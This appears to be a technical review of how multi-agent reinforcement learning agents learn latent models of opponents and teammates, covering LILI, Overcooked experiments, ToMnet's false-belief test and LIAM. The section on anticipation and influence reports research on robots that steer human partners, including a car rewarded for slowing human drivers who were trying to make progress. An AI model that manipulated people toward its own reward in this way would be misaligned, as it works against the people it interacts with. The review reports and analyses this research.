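# Learned models of opponents and teammates in multi-agent reinforcement learning

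## What it means to learn a model of another agent's strategy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other decision-makers, who may be opponents or teammates and are sometimes people. A program often does better if it can predict what the others will do. The component that makes these predictions is called an agent model, or an opponent model when the others are rivals. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe its task broadly as predicting any property of interest of the other agent, such as its actions, goals or beliefs.

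Designers used to write much of the model themselves. They listed a handful of player types, as hand-coded programs or as decision trees fitted to data, and the agent inferred from observed play which type it was facing. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) describes a more recent shift to neural networks that learn their own summary of a player. This summary, usually written z, is a short vector of numbers or a category. It is called the latent strategy because nobody observes it directly and the network has to infer it.

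### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

The simplest case has one agent and an environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s' with probability T(s' | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The central idea, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), is that the designer specifies the goal through the reward and the agent learns how to behave.

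The agent maximises the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as one now. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after each step. The agent normally doesn't know the transition function T or the reward function at the start and has to discover both by acting. This set-up is a Markov decision process, which rests on the strong assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

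A second agent upsets this. What follows the ego agent's action (the ego agent is the one under training) now depends on what the other agent does at the same moment, so the other agent's policy π₂ becomes part of the ego agent's environment. With two agents, the transition probability that the ego agent experiences is

P(s' | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · T(s' | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the other agent's possible actions b. T may be as fixed as the laws of physics, and P will still change whenever π₂ does. Suppose two delivery robots meet every day at a pair of corridors, and the other robot takes the left one on 90% of days. Entering on the left then means a blocked path nine times in ten. If the other robot cuts its habit to 20%, the same action in the same state has a very different result, although nobody has moved a wall.

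When several agents learn at once, each adapts to the latest behaviour of the others, which makes what they have learned out of date. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it can cause learning to cycle. A single learner faces a milder form, because its estimates of state values shift as its own policy improves. Albrecht and colleagues report that known convergence proofs for multi-agent learning cover only restricted settings, some limited to two agents with two actions each.

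A change in the other agent's policy matters more because the policy is hidden, so the ego agent cannot see the change coming. The ego agent sees at most the other agent's actions, and in some harder settings it sees only the effects of those actions on itself. Its problem is therefore partially observable even when it can see everything else in the environment.

### A strategy that holds for one interaction

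Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) formalized these difficulties in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, which introduced the LILI method. They divide time into interactions, which are bounded episodes such as one shot in air hockey or one encounter between two cars on the way to work. During interaction i, the other agent follows a single strategy z^i, which affects both the ego agent's transitions, T(s' | s, a, z^i), and its rewards, R(s, z^i). For example, a driver's strategy of overtaking changes both where the cars end up and whether an autonomous car succeeds in slowing the traffic behind it. For a fixed z^i, the ego agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but it can't observe z^i, so the problem is called a "hidden-parameter" Markov decision process.

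Between interactions the strategy can change, according to

z^(i+1) ∼ f(z^i, τ^i).

Here τ^i is the record of the states, actions and rewards of interaction i, ∼ means "drawn from", and f is the strategy dynamics, the rule by which the other agent moves from one strategy to the next. Xie and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that brakes for no visible reason. The driver behind it slows down the first time, but goes around it without hesitating at their next encounter. The braking is part of τ^i, so it affects the driver's next strategy through f.

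The ego agent can influence the other agent's strategy from one interaction to the next only if f depends on τ^i. Otherwise, the other agent changes on its own schedule, and the ego agent can predict the changes but not steer them. If f returns the same z every time, the problem reduces to identifying a fixed partner once. Some work drops the dynamics. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) draws a new partner with new hidden traits at the start of each episode, so nothing learned about the last partner carries over and the ego agent must do all its inference during the episode.

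The formulation is simple because it assumes that z stays constant during an interaction and that the last interaction is enough to predict the next strategy. Real partners can break both assumptions. A driver who changes their mind halfway through a merge breaks the first, and a person who holds a grudge for a month breaks the second. Xie and colleagues state that their approach requires the other agent to have predictable strategies that a compact summary can capture, and that this may not hold when the other agent is itself a reinforcement learner.

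A further assumption is that f stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) relaxes it by adding a second hidden quantity, φ, which describes the person's current rule for reacting and also drifts in response to the robot. In the paper's driving example, z represents whether a driver is currently defensive or aggressive, while φ represents how the driver responds to a car that cuts in. After being cut off enough times, a driver who used to yield starts to speed up instead. The paper describes methods built on z alone as approximations that hold φ constant.

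### Encoder, decoder and conditioned policy

Most methods that learn z have an encoder, a decoder, and a conditioned policy. The encoder is a network that maps experience, such as the record τ of the last interaction or the steps so far in the current one, to z. The decoder is a second network that predicts something observable from z and the current state and action. The conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), is the ego agent's ordinary policy with z as an extra input, so that it can act differently in the same state with different partners.

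The decoder is needed because no data set contains the other agent's "true" strategy, so z can't be trained directly against correct values. Instead, the designer picks a quantity that depends on the strategy and that the ego agent can record, and trains the encoder and decoder together to predict it. The prediction error passes back through the decoder into the encoder and adjusts what the encoder puts into z. If two partners lead to different outcomes, the decoder can predict both outcomes correctly only if the encoder gives the partners different values of z. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to use whatever distinctions the encoder has learned.

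Methods differ in what they train the decoder to predict. Xie and colleagues have it predict the next states and rewards of the following interaction, which the ego agent can record without observing the other agent's actions. Other methods predict those actions, which gives a more direct training signal but requires recording them, at least during training. Researchers also don't agree on what makes a summary good. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) cites two earlier criteria, that a summary should make it possible to simulate a policy and to distinguish it from others, but gives more weight to how well the summary predicts payoffs. A summary can be good for simulation but predict payoffs poorly. For example, it might reproduce nearly all of a poker player's play but miss the one habit that loses them money.

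A few numbers can be enough because the ego agent needs only those differences between partners that change its own transitions or rewards. A goalkeeper, for example, needs to know which side the ball will go to, but not the angle of the striker's knee. A full model of the other agent's policy would have to give its action in every situation. If the other agent is also modelling the ego agent, the full model has to contain a model of the ego agent, which contains a model of the other agent, and so on. Xie and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning of this kind quickly becomes intractable, and that using z avoids the regress. The Stanford AI Lab, in an account of the same work, compares this to how people interact: they probably track something much simpler than each other's every move, because their knowledge and computing power are limited.

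In the framework of Sagheb and colleagues, the ideal robot keeps a probability distribution over everything hidden about the person and plans how each of its own actions would shift that distribution. Exact solutions become infeasible as the states and actions gain dimensions. Latent-strategy methods replace the distribution with a single best guess and act as though it were correct, so the agent has no reason to try a small move just to find out what sort of partner it has. How finely the encoder distinguishes strategies also depends on the partners used in training. If it was trained on three kinds of opponent, it will probably place a fourth near one of the three, and the policy will respond accordingly, whether or not that response suits the new opponent.

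### Anticipation and influence

An ego agent can use z for anticipation or influence. Anticipation means predicting the other agent's upcoming strategy and choosing the best response, which is the behaviour that earns the most reward against that strategy. Influence means acting now so that the other agent later adopts a strategy that suits the ego agent better.

In an invented example, a partner alternates between strategies A and B, spending half the rounds on each. The ego agent receives a reward of 1 for matching A, 0.5 for matching B and 0 for a mismatch. It can also give up c of its reward in every round to keep the partner on A.

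| What the ego agent does | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.375 |
| Always plays A | 0.5 |
| Anticipates perfectly | 0.75 |
| Keeps the partner at A | 1 − c |

Influence beats perfect anticipation only when 1 − c is more than 0.75, so c must be below 0.25. If A and B were both worth 1, perfect anticipation would earn 1 a round, and influence could only reduce that. So an experiment in which all the partner's strategies are equally good for the ego agent cannot show that influence beats perfect anticipation, however well the method works.

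Always playing A, the strategy in the second row, is a fairer baseline than random guessing because it requires no model of the partner and a plain reinforcement learner could be expected to find it. It also sets a minimum accuracy that a model must exceed to be useful. Suppose the alternation is irregular and the model is right with probability p in rounds of either kind. Following its predictions earns 0.75p, which exceeds the baseline's 0.5 only when p is above two thirds. A model that is right 60% of the time has learned something true about the partner, but the ego agent would still do better by always playing A.

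Imperfect prediction can also give an agent a reason to influence its partner. If the agent earns 1 when it correctly predicts either of the partner's strategies and 0 when it is wrong, it averages 0.8 with a model that is right 80% of the time. Keeping the partner on one strategy is better if doing so reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.2. The gain comes from making the partner easy to predict, since neither strategy is better than the other.

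Anticipation and influence also differ in timing. Anticipation increases reward in the current interaction, while influence reduces reward now and increases it later. An agent trained to maximise only its reward in the current interaction will never choose to accept the loss c. For influence to emerge from reward alone, the discounted return has to span multiple interactions, and f has to depend on what the ego agent does.

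Sagheb and colleagues give a formal definition that fits the example. A robot's policy is influential if it earns more expected reward than the robot's initial policy and if the person behaves differently in response to it. A robot that startles people without earning more reward doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't require the change in behaviour to be good for the person. In their experiments, the robot car was rewarded for slowing the human driver down, while the drivers scored points for making progress.

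Those experiments also suggest that c will not stay constant when the partner is a person. The car planned its moves with a fixed game-theoretic model of how drivers react, not a learned z. Each of the 45 online participants and 10 people at a driving simulator met it 36 times. At first people tended to yield, except that the online group rarely did at the roundabout. By the end, the online participants were passing the car significantly more often and the simulator drivers were getting significantly further along the road. A latent-strategy method that holds f constant could have the same problem, but this study didn't test one.

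### Unfamiliar teammates and the Overcooked kitchen

People do something like this with one another, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Mon-Williams and colleagues define it as the general faculty for inferring and representing the hidden mental properties, such as goals, beliefs, desires and intentions, that drive other people's behaviour. A latent strategy may or may not amount to theory of mind. For example, a z that records "shoots left after a block on the right" predicts behaviour without representing anyone's goals or beliefs. Work on machine theory of mind directly addresses how much more a system needs before the term applies.

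Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with teammates the learner has never trained with. Mirsky and colleagues characterise it by three assumptions: the learner has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone shares a common objective. The learner can still influence what its teammates do, because their policies may depend on its actions. For example, if a teammate's policy is to fetch the plates when its partner goes for the onions, the learner can get it to fetch the plates by going for the onions.

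Cooperation with strangers is harder than competition in that wrongly assuming the other player is perfect can do more harm. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects to earn 3, but it earns 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner's best move and expects to earn 8, but the partner blunders and the agent earns 1, the worst result available.

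To study this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which many later experiments have used. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup delivered earns both cooks a reward of 20. A cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The five original layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but this strategy is not obvious at first. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did very well with those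 copies and much worse with a model of human play. They also did worse with real people, though the difference was smaller.

A good score with a new partner in Overcooked doesn't necessarily show that an agent has understood the partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and then paired them up. In the Counter Circuit layout, the average score fell from 163 with a copy to 59 with another agent. They then repeated the training but started episodes from a wider range of kitchen situations, taken from games between mismatched agents. Different agents still never trained together, yet the average score with new partners rose to 140. The agents improved because they stopped failing in situations their original training hadn't covered, not because they had learned anything about a partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude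 that unfamiliar situations cause most of the difficulty of playing with new partners in Overcooked. That seems right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two scores nearly vanished, but less complete for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained.

Part of the reason is that both cooks in the original game can see the entire kitchen, so neither has private information for the other to infer. OvercookedV2 restricts what each cook can see and hides some information. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes Overcooked as one of the most widely used benchmarks for playing with new partners, but tests its agents on one of the newer layouts. In that layout, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner picks up and puts in the pot.

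## Machine Theory of Mind: predicting agents by watching them

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to infer hidden facts about many different agents from their visible behaviour, as a cook might work out the recipe from a partner's choice of ingredients. Much of the later work that describes learned agent models as a "theory of mind" builds on this paper.

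ToMnet observes agents that move alone through small grid mazes, but never acts in the mazes itself. It receives recordings of one unlabelled agent's past episodes, sometimes with the opening of a current episode, and has to predict what that agent will do next. It has no access to the agent's reward function or policy, but it sees the whole maze even when the agent sees only a few squares around itself. The false-belief test depends on this difference in view.

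### Character, mental state and prediction

ToMnet has three parts. The character network turns each past episode into a vector and adds these vectors to describe what the agent is generally like. The mental state network takes the character vector and the current episode so far, and produces a second vector describing the agent's situation at that moment. The prediction network takes both vectors and the current state of the maze. It outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit. The character and mental state networks are encoders and the prediction network is a decoder, but ToMnet has no policy conditioned on the vectors.

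ToMnet trains on many agents, so its weights can hold only what those agents have in common, and the vectors must carry whatever distinguishes one agent from another. The weights therefore act as a prior, an expectation about agents in general, which the vectors update for the agent being observed. If ToMnet had trained on a single agent, it could have stored that agent's habits in its weights and ignored the past episodes.

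The simplest experiment allows an exact check. Each agent had fixed probabilities for its five actions, whatever the maze looked like. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. With α = 0.01 an agent nearly always repeats one action, while with α = 3 it mixes them. If an observer knows α and has seen n actions, k of which were "left", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next one is "left" as

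(k + α) / (n + 5α).

After a single "left", the formula gives a 96% probability of another "left" for α = 0.01 but only 25% for α = 3. ToMnet wasn't given the formula, but after training on 1,000 agents from one population, its estimates came close to the formula's. It also predicted agents from that population better than agents from others. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that this isn't surprising, since networks trained on many related inference problems generally learn to approximate Bayesian inference.

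### Goals and trained agents

The next agents pursued goals in mazes containing four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object and planned an optimal route to it. ToMnet could infer the preference from a few observations. Rabinowitz and colleagues then made movement very costly for 20% of the agents, so these agents usually went to the closest object. After watching an agent walk a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. After watching an agent take a green object that was the nearest one, it mostly predicted that the agent would take the nearest object again. ToMnet must therefore have used more than a tally of the objects each agent had taken.

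A harder test used agents that were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 new ones. The researchers made the new agents from only 30 separately trained networks, turning each into four agents by permuting the object types it saw, so they were less varied than 120 separately trained agents. The table gives ToMnet's prediction error on the new agents, where lower is better.

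| Vectors available to the prediction network | Next action | Object consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, shuffled between agents | 2.02 | 0.77 |

The errors for the next action are average negative log probabilities. An error of 1.12 corresponds to giving the true action a probability of about 33%, and 0.73 to about 48%. The character vector accounts for nearly all the improvement in predicting which object the agent will consume, as one would expect of a lasting preference. The last row shows a risk of acting on such vectors. With vectors from the wrong agent, the network predicts worse than uniform guessing among five actions, which gives an error of 1.61.

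### The false-belief test

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box, and a researcher asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the basket" apparently understands that Sally can have a false belief.

In the gridworld version, an agent had to visit a subgoal before consuming its preferred object. When it reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed more distant swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues constructed cases in which the agent saw its preferred object, walked away to the subgoal, and then either saw or missed a swap. Seeing the swap made the agent much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position, while a swap it missed didn't change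 its next move.

ToMnet predicted this pattern even though its own input included every swap. Across a wider sample of mazes, its predictions changed less sharply at the edge of the agent's field of view than the agent's behaviour did, so it somewhat overestimated the effect of swaps the agent couldn't see. When the agents' fields of view varied, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour roughly how far each could see and adjusted its predictions. A version of ToMnet trained without swaps also predicted the pattern, so the network can't have simply memorised how agents respond to them.

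ToMnet could still have passed the test without representing beliefs. The test measures how much a swap changes ToMnet's predictions. A network that had learned only that next moves depend mostly on nearby squares would predict little change after a distant swap, and it could learn this from ordinary episodes without swaps. It would need a different radius for agents with different fields of view, but responding to things within, say, four squares is still a behavioural tendency. The result shows that ToMnet doesn't make predictions as if the agent had all the information ToMnet has, but it doesn't establish that ToMnet keeps a separate record of where the agent thinks the object is.

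Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to predict beliefs explicitly. They had the agents report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. The reports were a side output that didn't affect the agents' actions. The researchers say the method probably won't scale, partly because there are no labels for other people's beliefs.

### A planner that acts on inferred intentions

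Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to future work to put ToMnet inside an agent that has to act among others, and later methods such as LIAM feed latent vectors to a policy. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) instead uses a planner that acts on its inferences but learns nothing. Lim, Tio and Ong built it for their own Overcooked-like game and listed the possible intentions by hand, such as picking up an ingredient, chopping it or serving a soup.

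After each move by a teammate, the planner applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | g, s) · P(g | s),

where g is a possible subtask, a is the teammate's last action and s is the state of the kitchen. The planner gives every subtask equal odds beforehand and finds P(a | g, s) by simulating a teammate who takes the shortest route to g. Suppose only two subtasks are possible, and a step to the left occurs in 80% of simulated trips to the onions and 20% of trips to the serving point. A teammate who steps left is then heading for the onions with probability 0.8. If the planner wants the same subtask and the teammate is closer, it leaves the subtask to the teammate and picks another. Unlike ToMnet, it forms no lasting impression of anyone.

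Lim and colleagues recruited 111 people, who each played five kitchens with the planner, with a version that ignored its teammate's intentions, or with another person. People who played with the intention-inferring planner scored 121.8 points more per kitchen than those who played with the other version (95% confidence interval 69.7 to 173.9). A soup served as soon as its order appears earns 150 points, so the gain is slightly less than one such soup in 500 time steps. Pairs of people, who weren't allowed to talk or gesture, scored highest.

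The planner helped most in kitchens where the tasks were far apart and a wasted trip took more time. It is less clear how much of the gain came from inferring intentions. Lim and colleagues point out that their rule amounts to leaving a task to whoever is closer, but they didn't test a planner that used distances alone. I expect such a planner would capture part of the benefit, though it would sometimes leave a task to a nearby teammate who was busy with another.

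### Does the label fit?

Theory of mind, in the strict sense of representing hidden mental states, requires more than prediction. But *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that theory of mind is hard to distinguish from a pre-learned response by behaviour alone.

Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café to one further away. She may prefer the second café, or she may think the first is closed. A summary that records only "goes to the far café" predicts tomorrow's walk equally well in either case. But if someone tells her that the first café is open, she is likely to change her route only if she had thought it was closed. A model that represents beliefs and goals separately should be able to predict this, and should also handle combinations of beliefs and goals that were absent from its training data.

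There is a reasonable case that ToMnet has part of a theory of mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that people understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons, and that a model of an agent should be judged by how much it helps with prediction and planning. By that standard, adjusting for what each agent can see counts as part of a theory of mind. When they limited how much information the character vector could carry, the agent's field of view and its preferred object ended up in different dimensions, which is some of the separation the stricter reading requires. But these are lasting traits, not beliefs about where a particular object is.

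*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) offers further support from a different network. Trained only on questions about what one character believes, the network could also answer questions about what one character believes about another's belief. A list of behavioural habits would not obviously extend this way.

Attempts to replicate and stress-test such results have been less encouraging. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin built a variant called ToMnet-N (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). It predicted trajectories accurately, including in a false-belief test, but they attribute this mostly to pattern recognition, partly because about 10% of the training data involved false-belief scenarios. The point about training data doesn't apply to the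 original ToMnet, which showed the same result with no swaps in training. They also observe that ToMnet needed millions of trajectories, while young children need very little exposure. This shows that the ability develops differently in the two cases, but it doesn't settle what the trained network represents.

Tests on unfamiliar combinations of beliefs are more informative. In *Standoff*, a game described by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024), a player chooses among five boxes, two of which hold treats, while a dominant opponent takes whichever box it wants. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view as the treats move, so the player's best choice depends on what the opponent believes. A network with no theory-of-mind components scored at least 97% on the kinds of cases it had trained on. On new kinds, it did well only where the choices it had already learned happened to be right.

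In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda solved every case of the puzzle with hand-written modules for perception, belief and decision, so the puzzle itself is not the problem. When they replaced modules with neural networks, using the same parameters for the player's beliefs and its opponent's was not enough for robust generalisation. These networks were not ToMnets, but the results show that a network can be highly accurate on false-belief cases and still fail to reason about beliefs in general.

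*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the café test. Its simulated pedestrians have preferences among 24 places and beliefs about which are open. The model estimates preferences and beliefs separately, then predicts the destination from both estimates and the walk so far, so the researchers can edit either estimate. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a taste for one category of place raised the predicted probability of a destination in that category by 0.34 on average. Marking the destination as closed in the estimated beliefs reliably lowered its probability, but didn't consistently raise the probability of similar open places.

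The model's belief estimates were weak, reaching only 33% on a score that combines how many false beliefs it finds with how many of its guesses are right. Removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than a percentage point. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) found a similarly small benefit in another simulation, where explicit belief prediction raised accuracy at predicting intentions by at most 1.9 points. If beliefs add so little to prediction, there is little reason to expect a network trained only to predict to represent them separately. Doering and colleagues, who trained their model on the true mental states, say that without such labels nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned behaviour that correlates with them.

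I think ToMnet has a theory of mind only in the functional sense that it predicts agents' behavior partly from what they want and what they can see. A latent strategy that records how a partner tends to play need not represent either. The term now covers quite different systems. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses it for a network that estimates which of several predefined intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion, and learns from correct labels supplied by the game. This network and Lim and colleagues' planner both represent intentions explicitly, but neither has to represent a partner's false beliefs.

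## LIAM: inferring another agent's behaviour from one's own observations

ToMnet made its predictions from recordings that showed the whole maze. An agent working alongside others rarely sees that much. A warehouse robot can see another robot only when nothing stands between them, and it never sees the other's sensor readings. A poker player sees the opponent's cards only after the hand is over, if at all. In *Opponent Modelling with Local Information Variational Autoencoders*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) asked whether an agent could model another using only its own observations and actions. Their method, which they revised in 2021 and named Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses the other agent's data only during training.

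### What earlier methods had to observe

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) built an early neural opponent model in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and added a second network to summarise the opponent. They chose the second network's inputs by hand. In a small grid version of soccer, these included how often the opponent had made each kind of move and how often the learner had lost the ball to it. The second network had no decoder, so it learned only from errors in the reward estimates.

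The soccer opponent attacked in some games and defended in others, at random. The table gives the average reward against each type.

| Learner | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Trained against both, with opponent network | 0.875 | 0.493 |

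Without the opponent network, a learner that faces both types does nearly as well as possible against the defender but falls 0.086 short against the attacker. Adding the network closes about three quarters of that gap and barely reduces performance against the defender.

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, replaced the hand-chosen statistics with a learned encoder. It takes an episode of another agent's observations and actions and averages over the steps to produce one vector, z. Training uses two episodes of the same agent. The encoder summarises one, and a decoder has to predict the agent's actions in the other from z and the agent's observations. What happened in the first episode won't be repeated exactly in the second, so z helps only if it captures habits that carry over. A further loss, d, separates different agents:

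d = 1 / (1 + exp(‖z − z₋‖ − ‖z − z₊‖))².

Here z and z₊ come from two episodes of one agent, z₋ comes from an episode of another, and ‖·‖ is the distance between vectors. The loss is ¼ when the two distances are equal and approaches 0 as z₋ moves away from z.

In simulated sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, an agent whose policy received these vectors won 67% of its matches against an agent trained without them. In a cooperative game where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, the vectors made almost no difference with familiar listeners but raised the average reward with new ones from −18.99 to −17.20. To compute the vectors, however, the ego agent needs a record of what the other agent observed as well as what it did.

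Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a model that had such a record with one that didn't. Both were variational autoencoders, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over z instead of a single value. One encoder read the opponent's observations and actions, while the other read only the ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards, plus a signal for the end of the episode. In both cases, the decoder had to reproduce the opponent's actions. At each step the loss was

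−E[log p(b | õ, z)] + β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where b and õ are the opponent's action and observation, and q is the encoder's distribution given the record τ that it reads. The first term is the prediction error. The second measures how far q is from a standard bell curve and so limits how much detail z can carry, with β setting the strength of the limit.

Papoudakis and Albrecht trained each agent against five opponents in each of four games and tested it against five others. Against familiar opponents, the agent with full access to the other agent's information earned more reward in every game than the one with only local information. Against new opponents, it did poorly in the two games that depend on messages, which they attribute to overfitting.

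### How LIAM works

LIAM keeps the local encoder but drops the probability distribution. At each time step t, a recurrent network reads the ego agent's current observation and previous action and outputs z_t. The network carries memory from earlier steps, so z_t can depend on everything in the episode so far. The policy uses z_t and the current observation to choose an action. The memory starts empty in every episode because the other agent may have changed.

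During training, the simulator also records the other agent's observation õ_t and action b_t. A decoder tries to reconstruct both from z_t. For an episode of H steps, the loss is

L = (1/H) Σ [ ‖g(z_t) − õ_t‖² − log q(b_t | z_t) ],

where g(z_t) is the reconstructed observation and q(b_t | z_t) is the probability the decoder gives to the action that the other agent actually took. The second term is the same negative log probability that measured ToMnet's errors.

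This loss trains the encoder and decoder. A separate reinforcement learning loss trains the policy, and its gradient doesn't flow back into the encoder, so z_t contains whatever helps to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions, whether or not it helps the ego agent earn reward. The decoder is needed only during training. Afterwards, the ego agent can compute z_t from its own observations and actions alone.

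A game called double speaker-listener shows most clearly why the decoder should reconstruct what the other agent sees. Two agents each have a colour and must move to the landmark of the same colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but different partners use different codes, so the ego agent has to work out what its partner's messages mean. The partner's observation includes the ego agent's colour. An encoder that helps to reconstruct this observation must therefore extract that colour from the partner's behaviour, and the ego agent needs it to choose the right landmark.

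Papoudakis and colleagues trace an episode in which the ego agent is red. At the start, the decoder's values for the three colours are all close to 0.3. The agent sends various messages and observes how its partner moves in response. By step 7 the value for blue is highest, and the agent is moving towards the blue landmark. After step 10 the value for red is highest, and the agent changes direction. Over many episodes, the decoder identified both the ego agent's colour and the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy after 10 steps.

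This differs in two ways from the latent strategies described so far. First, z_t changes during the episode and combines the partner's habits with facts about the current situation, including one about the ego agent. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, episodes with the same partner formed several clusters, which they think may reflect the colours and messages involved. Second, the ego agent can learn to probe its partner. Its reward covers the whole episode and its estimate keeps updating, so a message that brings no immediate reward can increase later reward by drawing out a revealing response.

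### What the experiments found

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in two other games. In level-based foraging, two agents collect food on a grid, and some items require both agents' combined strength. In predator-prey, the ego agent is the prey and sees the three predators only when they are close. Each game had a pool of ten fixed policies for the other agent or agents. In foraging, four were simple rules, such as going to the closest food, and six were trained with reinforcement learning.

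The paper compares LIAM with an upper baseline that could still see the other agent's observations and actions after training, and a lower baseline with no agent model. The lower baseline also had a recurrent network, so LIAM's advantage over it can't come from memory alone. In all three games, LIAM's returns, averaged over five runs, were closer to the upper baseline's than to the lower baseline's. The paper shows these returns only as learning curves, with no table of final scores.

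Another baseline learned to identify which of the ten policies it was facing. It came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies use distinct codes, but did worse in the other two games, where it couldn't tell the policies apart. The gap between the two methods grew considerably in a test of double speaker-listener with 100 partners, built by combining every message code with every way of moving. The baseline's policy has to learn what to do for each of the 100 labels, while LIAM can reuse what it has learned about a code with every partner that uses it.

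In double speaker-listener, LIAM's returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's actions or only the partner's observations, so both halves of the loss matter. Returns fell furthest when the decoder used none of the partner's data and instead predicted the ego agent's own next observation and action. A variational version also did worse than LIAM, probably because the second term of its loss restricted z too much.

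These returns come from games against the same ten policies that LIAM had trained with, so they show that it can recognise and respond to familiar partners from limited information. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) reported less favourable results in *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems*, where they used LIAM as a baseline for their own method. In a simulated company with up to 100 employees, where each agent received unreliable reports of what the others had done, LIAM converged on clearly suboptimal policies. In a battle between two teams of ten, it eventually performed almost as well as their method, though with more variation, but it fell behind when agents could retreat and reappear elsewhere on the field. Both settings are quite different from the small games that LIAM was built for.

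Papoudakis and colleagues state two limits of LIAM. The other agent's actions have to affect what the ego agent observes, since otherwise the encoder has no information about that agent's behaviour and learns only an average over all partners. They also expect the method to struggle with images, because reconstructing every pixel wastes effort on details unrelated to the other agent. A further limit is that training requires the other agent's observations, which are easy to record in a simulator but much harder to obtain from a person.

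### What the latent should be trained to predict

LIAM learns to predict the other agent's current observation and action. Other targets are possible, and early results suggested that no choice is always best. In a quiz game where the learner had to decide when to buzz in, He et al. tried adding the opponent's next action as a second prediction target. This raised the average score from 1.04 to 1.34 points for the version that fed the opponent summary into the Q-network, but lowered it from 1.29 to 1.00 for a version that combined several sets of reward estimates with weights based on the opponent.

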